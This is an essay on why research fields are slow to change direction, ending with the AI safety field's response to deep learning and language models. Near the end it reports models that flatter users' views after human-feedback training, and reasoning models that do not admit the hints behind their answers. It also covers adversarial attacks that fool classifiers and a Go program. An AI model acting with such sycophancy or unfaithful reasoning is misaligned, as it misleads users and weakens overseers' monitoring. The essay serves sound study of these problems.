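The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, used a National Library of Medicine program to find other papers on similar subjects, and counted each set of related papers as a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields whose eminent scientist had died with 31,142 whose eminent scientist was still alive, matching them on features such as the scientist's age and the citations to the original paper.

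After a star researcher died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The growth came mostly from people who had done little or no work there before. Judged by citations, their papers were unusually good, and the number in the top 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent.

In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications and only three edited journals, so few could have been shutting out rivals directly. Outsiders may have been unwilling to challenge a famous name, since their output rose by about 13 per cent after the death of a more cited star and only 4 per cent after that of a less cited one. Former co-authors may also have protected a subfield. Where those co-authors had sat on NIH panels, Azoulay and colleagues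 found no clear growth in outsiders' output, even after the most cited stars died. These comparisons between kinds of subfield are only correlational.

The study provides less evidence about technological upheavals than its title suggests. The outsiders mostly brought newer ideas to the subfield's usual questions, and their total output did not rise, so they probably did less work on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields where people work alone or depend on very expensive equipment. They also cite three earlier tests that found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do.

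In two of the main cases, the leaders sped up the response. Berg and Watson helped start the pause in their own field. Bernard Brodie, who had edited one of the first books on atomic strategy in 1946, was also among the first to write publicly about the hydrogen bomb. Computer security fits Planck's remark better, because senior academics resisted practical work on attacks. Even there, Anderson's panel of insiders warned about networks as early as 1972.

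### The price of a new topic

NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes sets money aside for a subject it wants them to study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these targeted calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. Myers scored how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier papers and checked which scientists applied. A call one standard deviation further from a scientist's past work had to offer four times the expected grant money to be equally likely to draw an application. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of such a shift at an extra $1 million a year.

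One standard deviation is a small change of subject. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be an average one. The difference between those two projects corresponds to the fourfold increase. The increase is that large partly because a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000, and partly because some knowledge is useful only for the old subject.

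Closeness to past work affected who applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the effect of closeness was about 100 times larger for scientists in the closest 1 per cent than for those at the 80th percentile. NIH staff told Myers that they used the calls to fill gaps, so the topics may have been already unattractive to scientists. Scientists might need less money to switch to a subject that frightened or excited them. Myers also found that the scientists who answered the calls were more productive, perhaps enough to more than repay the extra cost.

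In the histories, money mattered most for security researchers, whom the Defense Department was paying mainly to work on shared computers. The Air Force was already paying RAND to think about bombing, and the biologists needed little more than the cost of a few meetings.

### Causes that the histories suggest

The table sets these three causes beside four others that the histories suggest.

| Possible cause of delay | Recombinant DNA | Hydrogen bomb | Computer networks |
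|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | Low | Low at RAND | High |
| Established leaders | Sped up the response | Sped up the response | Mixed |
| Money tied to the old problem | No | Not at RAND | Yes |
| Tools and standards built for the old problem | Little effect | Helped speed, but hid fallout | Strong effect |
| Lack of access to information | No | Yes, outside RAND | Little effect |
| No visible harm | Did not prevent action | Did not prevent action | Probably delayed action until 1988 |
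| Dependence on others to adopt a safeguard | Slight | Strong | Strong |

Old tools help when the new danger resembles the old one. Biologists could borrow air locks and filtered cabinets from people who worked with deadly microbes. Security researchers, by contrast, had a definition of security, methods of proof and a government grading system that were all designed for a computer with one owner. They could make steady progress on securing such computers for years, which gave them less reason to move to other problems.

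Secrecy kept RAND's conclusions from most other strategists, but research communities can also respond slowly to public information. Anyone could read Shor's proof about quantum computers, yet cryptographers took twelve years to hold a conference on it.

The biologists, RAND and the researchers who proposed safeguards for gene drives all responded before there was visible harm. But the biologists and gene drive researchers could change their own experiments, and the Air Force paid RAND to think about wars that had not happened. Security researchers needed manufacturers and customers to spend money on protection against attacks that few of them had seen. Visible harm probably matters most when the response depends on people who do not share the researchers' worry.

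Dependence on others fits the order in which protections came into use, first for recombinant DNA, then for the hydrogen bomb and last for networks. It explains less well why researchers were slow to change direction, because nobody needed a manufacturer's permission to study network attacks. It may have slowed them indirectly by making it seem pointless to design protections that nobody would buy.

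A good fit is not strong evidence for these causes, because the last four come from the same histories they are supposed to explain. With seven causes and three cases, almost any pattern of delays would have a plausible explanation.

### What speeds a response

A public shock can overcome several of these causes of delay at once. The Morris worm brought security researchers together within a week. The Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017 led Congress to ask for research, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for work on dangerous microbes. But a shock can send people in the wrong direction. Sputnik led American officials to try to match Soviet rockets, when Wohlstetter thought they should be protecting their bombers.

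A funder can act quickly by attaching conditions to work that researchers already want to do. Myers found that attracting scientists to an unfamiliar topic takes a lot of money, but NIH imposed its interim rules on recombinant DNA work the day after the Asilomar meeting without paying anyone to change topics. However, such rules apply only to researchers who take the funder's money.

The evidence that newcomers change direction more readily is weaker than their reputation suggests. They have no old work to defend, and Janet Mertz, a graduate student, stopped her experiment before Berg had decided what to do. But Hill and colleagues found that older scientists were more likely than younger ones to move into COVID research. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academic researchers how hypothetical grants would change their plans. Longer grants made only those with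 tenure more willing to take risks, which suggests that young scientists need job security as well as new ideas to change direction.

Changing fields also sets newcomers back. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral applicants from other disciplines were at a disadvantage. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field removed about three quarters of this disadvantage. Those who enrolled from another discipline were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

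More recent data show the same pattern. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average pivot of late-career authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while that of junior authors hardly changed. AI tools may also make young scientists more cautious. In a January 2026 study described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, James Evans and colleagues found that authors who used AI to write papers published more and advanced faster, but that the tools favoured well-established fields.

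Experienced people from neighbouring fields may be a better source of change. Most of the outsiders who entered a subfield after a star researcher's death had already published elsewhere, so they brought skills with them.

### When waiting is reasonable

A community that changes direction early may follow an idea that does not work. If British physicists had followed Leo Szilárd in the mid-1930s, they might have wasted years on the wrong elements, or they might have discovered fission sooner, when German physicists could still read about it in the journals.

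The danger may also turn out not to be real, as with recombinant DNA. Even when it is real, the first remedy may be flawed. For example, a company that adopted the quantum-resistant scheme SIKE early would have had to replace it once researchers broke it.

Work on the old problem may also keep its value. In the 1970s, designers of secure computers hoped to prove a whole security kernel correct, not just its design. Researchers in Australia did this in 2009 for a small kernel, seL4, and engineers can now use it in networked machines. Azoulay and colleagues add that a young field may benefit when its leaders keep outsiders away for a while, because shared methods and assumptions let researchers build on one another's results.

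Whether a field should wait for more evidence before changing direction depends on how much harm the delay could do. Suppose a field thinks a new danger has a one in five chance of being real, and expects to know in two years. Changing direction now would waste 100 person-years of work if the danger is not real, an expected loss of 80 person-years. Waiting would do harm equal to 300 person-years if the danger is real, an expected loss of 60, so waiting is slightly better. If the harm were ten times as great, the expected loss from waiting would be 600, and the field should change direction immediately.

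A community can usually respond with less effort by moving a few people instead of everyone. In the same example, ten people could study the danger for two years. If the danger proved unreal, they would have wasted 20 person-years, and if it proved real, their head start might prevent half the harm. The expected loss would be 16 plus 30, or 46, which is lower than for either turning or waiting. If the harm were ten times as large, the expected loss would be 316, and turning at once would still be best.

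A field can have good reasons to put off changing direction for years, but they seldom justify ignoring a warning or refusing to pay a few people to check it. RAND's study team and the seven scientists who met at MIT were small groups of this kind, and they left most of their colleagues free to carry on, apart from the few experiments that the biologists asked everyone to postpone. Computer security had such a group in Anderson's panel, but the Air Force did not keep paying for the work.

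## How the AI safety field's response to deep learning compares

The AI safety field turned to deep learning about four to five years after the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won that autumn by a record margin, which persuaded many researchers that large neural networks worked. The table lists the dates of the field's response.

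| Event | Date | What happened | Time from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1951 | Alan Turing writes that thinking machines may one day take control | −61 years |
| Demonstration | Autumn 2012 | A neural network wins the ImageNet competition | Start of the count |
| First joint act | January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter and a list of research priorities | 2¼ years |
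| Reorientation | June 2016 to June 2017 | Researchers restate safety problems in terms of modern machine learning, then test a remedy | 3¾ to 4¾ years |
| Protection in general use | November 2022 (partial) | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which it trained with human feedback | 10 years |

Turing was writing about thinking machines in general. Warnings about deep learning itself came soon after the ImageNet result, though few people heard them. David Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that before he watched Hinton's online course in late 2012, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Afterward, he thought it was more like a couple of decades. In 2013 he joined a leading deep learning group in Montreal and found that most of the experts had not considered the danger. When he told his labmates that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

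*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), published that June, was the first clear sign of reorientation. It described five kinds of accident, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its vision so that it sees no mess. It might throw out something valuable because it can't ask about every item, try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use office habits on a factory floor where they are dangerous. Researchers could study all of these with existing methods. Olah's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

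A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested a way to teach a neural network a goal that nobody can write down. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. One network learned to predict these choices by scoring each moment, and another learned to act in ways that raised the score. If one clip's scores total 2 and the other's total 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e² ÷ (e² + e), or about 73 per cent. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

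Publication counts suggest a similar date. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth from 2016, which it attributes partly to deep learning. Even MIRI, whose earlier work was mostly mathematical theory, had a research agenda for machine learning systems by 2016, according to its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

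The field changed largely because new people joined it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, but the number of papers on it hardly changed, from about six to about eight. Over the same period, safety papers grew from about 35 to about 1,290, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers. The figures exclude the many researchers who publish only on internet forums, but they suggest that newcomers outnumbered the theorists rather than converting them.

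### Other starting points

The count could also start in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, or in May 2020, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-3. The table gives the lags in years.

| Counting from | Concrete problems, June 2016 | Human preferences, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result, autumn 2012 | 3¾ | 4¾ | 10 |
| AlphaGo's win, March 2016 | ¼ | 1¼ | 6¾ |
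| GPT-3, May 2020 | −4 | −3 | 2½ |

The field's response looks quick if the danger began with systems that choose actions, such as AlphaGo, and early if it began with general-purpose language models. It would look much slower if the danger were dated to the 1990s, when small neural networks were already reading handwritten cheques. But those networks did not persuade many researchers that large ones would work. As late as 2009, a professor introduced Krueger to the idea of large neural networks, then told the class that they didn't work.

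A critic who thinks a field has not reoriented until it has rewritten its central argument could also choose a later end point. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) set out the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI in terms of how people actually train neural networks. Using that paper as the end point would make the lag almost ten years, counting from the ImageNet result.

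### The argument from precedent

A defender of the field can argue from the historical cases:

- Comparable research communities took years to turn to a new technology.
- AI safety belongs with those communities.
- Its delay therefore needs no special explanation, such as unusual stubbornness or poor judgement.

The historical cases support the first premise only loosely. Across the eight cases with usable dates, the median time to reorientation was two or three years, and AI safety took longer. The biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, gene drives and embryo editing and the physicists who turned to the chain reaction were all faster than AI safety. Only the cryptographers facing quantum computers and the security researchers facing networks were clearly slower. AI safety's delay is within the known range, but nobody can say how common such a delay is from so few cases, none of which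 involve a community that failed to respond.

Grace's study of Asilomar is relevant to the second premise because she compared the biologists' situation with that of AI safety in 2015. For the comparison, she chose features that made work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | AI safety in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but familiar kinds of harm | Unfamiliar outcomes, such as government by machines |
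| Leading scientists | Many were worried, and some led the response | AI researchers seldom led, and experts seemed more divided |
| Difficulty of judging the risk | High, with much speculation | About the same |
| Value of the work if the danger is unreal | Mostly low, apart from better laboratory habits | High for some work, low for the rest |
| Feedback on whether the work helps | Little, because a mistake might be disastrous | Little, for the same reason |
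| Years of advance notice | Almost none | Mostly fifteen or more |

Grace concluded that the cases were fairly similar except in scientists' support and advance notice, and that they differed more in notice. Both factors affect how quickly a field responds. Berg could put off his own experiment and ask colleagues who respected him to do the same, while Krueger was a student trying to persuade his professors. In an email argument about the 2015 open letter, Krueger sent 21 messages and Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, sent 11. Krueger remembers Bengio attributing the concern to people reading too much science fiction.

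People who expect a danger decades from now have less reason to hurry, but they also have more time to prepare, and AI safety researchers had made preparation their purpose. A delay that was forgivable in the biologists, who had not set out to foresee anything, is therefore harder to forgive in a field whose founders were trying to look ahead.

The AI safety case has become more like the recombinant DNA case since Grace wrote. In May 2023, according to the magazine Asterisk, hundreds of people signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But this support came too late to affect how quickly the field responded to deep learning between 2012 and 2017.

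### The closest case

Computer security is a closer match for those years. Its researchers had a theory that suited shared computers but not open networks, and early AI safety had a similar problem. According to Asterisk, people in the last half of the twentieth century usually imagined AI as a system that engineers would design by writing code. It might have explicit rules for choosing actions and rewrite its own program. With deep learning, engineers write the training procedure, but the network's behaviour comes from the data and rewards, so nobody can simply read its goals in the code.

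Both groups could also make steady progress on the older problem. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* summarises interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Nine worried that the field relied too much on certain theoretical arguments. Two criticised MIRI's reliance on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner that no real computer could run. The interviews were informal and the experts were asked about mistakes, so these numbers do not show what most of the field thinks.

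Unlike AI safety researchers, security researchers could test their ideas on the systems they wanted to protect, and they broke into many of these. Evan Hubinger, one of the 17 experts, defended MIRI's early theoretical work by arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is a reasonable case for having some theorists, but people could have learned from narrower systems. In late 2013, for example, machine learning researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that changes to a photograph too small to see could make a neural network misidentify it.

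One reader of the interviews suggested that the field missed a later chance, to study the weaknesses of Go programs. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, describes in *AGI Safety* how his colleagues beat KataGo, a program far better at Go than any person. They let it surround a group of stones and then surrounded the surrounding stones, a threat that KataGo did not detect. An automated opponent using such weaknesses won 72 per cent of its games, even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. The researchers published this work in 2022 and 2023, but the reader pointed out that a strong, freely available Go program had existed since 2017. Hubinger's defence is therefore stronger for the years before 2017 than after.

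Gleave recalls that the leading AI developers began to set up their own safety teams after 2016. Safety researchers on those teams then worked beside the people making the technology, as Berg's colleagues had. The AI safety field's delay arose more like the one in computer security, but the field has since worked more like the recombinant DNA researchers did.

### Whether an ordinary delay is an excuse

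The AI safety field responded to deep learning quickly compared with the cryptographers and security researchers, who also had to replace tools or theories that they had built for something else. This comparison is fairer than one with physicists and gene drive researchers, who turned to their new subjects almost at once but were making the discoveries themselves. Those two faster cases do mean that defenders of AI safety are not quite right if they say critics demand a speed no field has shown.

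Critics can answer that the field's response should be judged against the pace of the technology. If the field had responded to ChatGPT as slowly as it did to the ImageNet result, it would have reoriented between August 2026 and August 2027. By then the systems it was studying would have been obsolete for years. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had to use a fictional robot to illustrate the safety problems they described, but by 2026 real AI agents were doing safety research.

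The power of nuclear bombs and the size of the Internet also grew fast, but a government had to build each bomb, and people had to buy and connect each computer. An AI company can give a new model to all its customers on the same day, and Asterisk reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users within weeks. AI also helps people build more AI, while bombs and recombinant bacteria could not help their makers in this way. The critics are right that a delay of four or five years does more harm now than it did in any of the historical cases.

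The two sides are partly answering different questions. Precedent is good evidence that the field wasn't unusually stubborn, because other capable people were as slow or slower to respond when their theories stopped fitting. But it doesn't show that the field responded in time, and the record on that is mixed. Christiano and colleagues published their method more than five years before OpenAI used a version of it in ChatGPT, so the field was early for that use.

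However, training with human feedback gives only partial protection, because it rewards an AI for answers that people like. Asterisk repeats the researcher Ajeya Cotra's example that if the Catholic Church had trained an AI this way in about 1500, it would have marked the AI down for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Gleave describes a milder form of this in GPT-4 and Claude 2, which tended to praise an argument if the user liked it and criticise it if the user did not. Training with human feedback made some kinds of flattery worse.

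### Responses to newer AI

The field has responded faster to later advances, at least in producing its first studies. The table shows the lag between each of three advances and an early safety study of it. If an earlier study exists, the true lag is shorter.

| Advance | Early safety study | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result, autumn 2012 | December 2013: tiny changes to a picture fool neural networks | About 15 months |
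| GPT-3, May 2020 | September 2020: tests of whether GPT-3 can write extremist propaganda | Under 4 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | January 2025: tests of whether reasoning models admit what influenced their answers | 4 months |

Safety researchers at OpenAI had started working on language models before GPT-3. In September 2019 they used human preferences to train GPT-2, which the company had announced that February. A year later they used the same approach to train larger models to write summaries.

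The 2025 study tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Developers could read this text to catch a model planning something harmful, but only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. James Chua and Owain Evans added hints to test questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. The reasoning models mentioned the hint more often than ordinary ones, but far from always. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that in a similar test its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time.

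These researchers had a head start because others had run such tests on ordinary language models in 2023. They also had less to learn than the theorists of 2012, since a reasoning model is a language model with further training.

A first study is a much smaller step than reorienting the field. Language models had probably become a main subject of safety research by 2022 or 2023, two or three years after GPT-3. If so, the field took roughly half as long as it had taken to turn to deep learning. But part of the improvement in first studies may come simply from having more research groups. If twenty groups each take five years on average to study a new danger, with the same chance of finishing in any month, the first result will appear after about three months on average, even though no group is faster than before.

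AI may shorten a later stage of the response. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five AI agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, that work in parallel on a known fault in another model. Each reads a survey of earlier research, proposes a remedy, retrains the model and sends it to a separate evaluator, which keeps some of the test data hidden. The agents see one another's scores on a leaderboard and keep trying for up to 48 hours. Research that might have taken people months can therefore take two days. But someone must first notice the fault and work out how to measure it, so faster research of this kind would not have helped RAND's analysts notice fallout.
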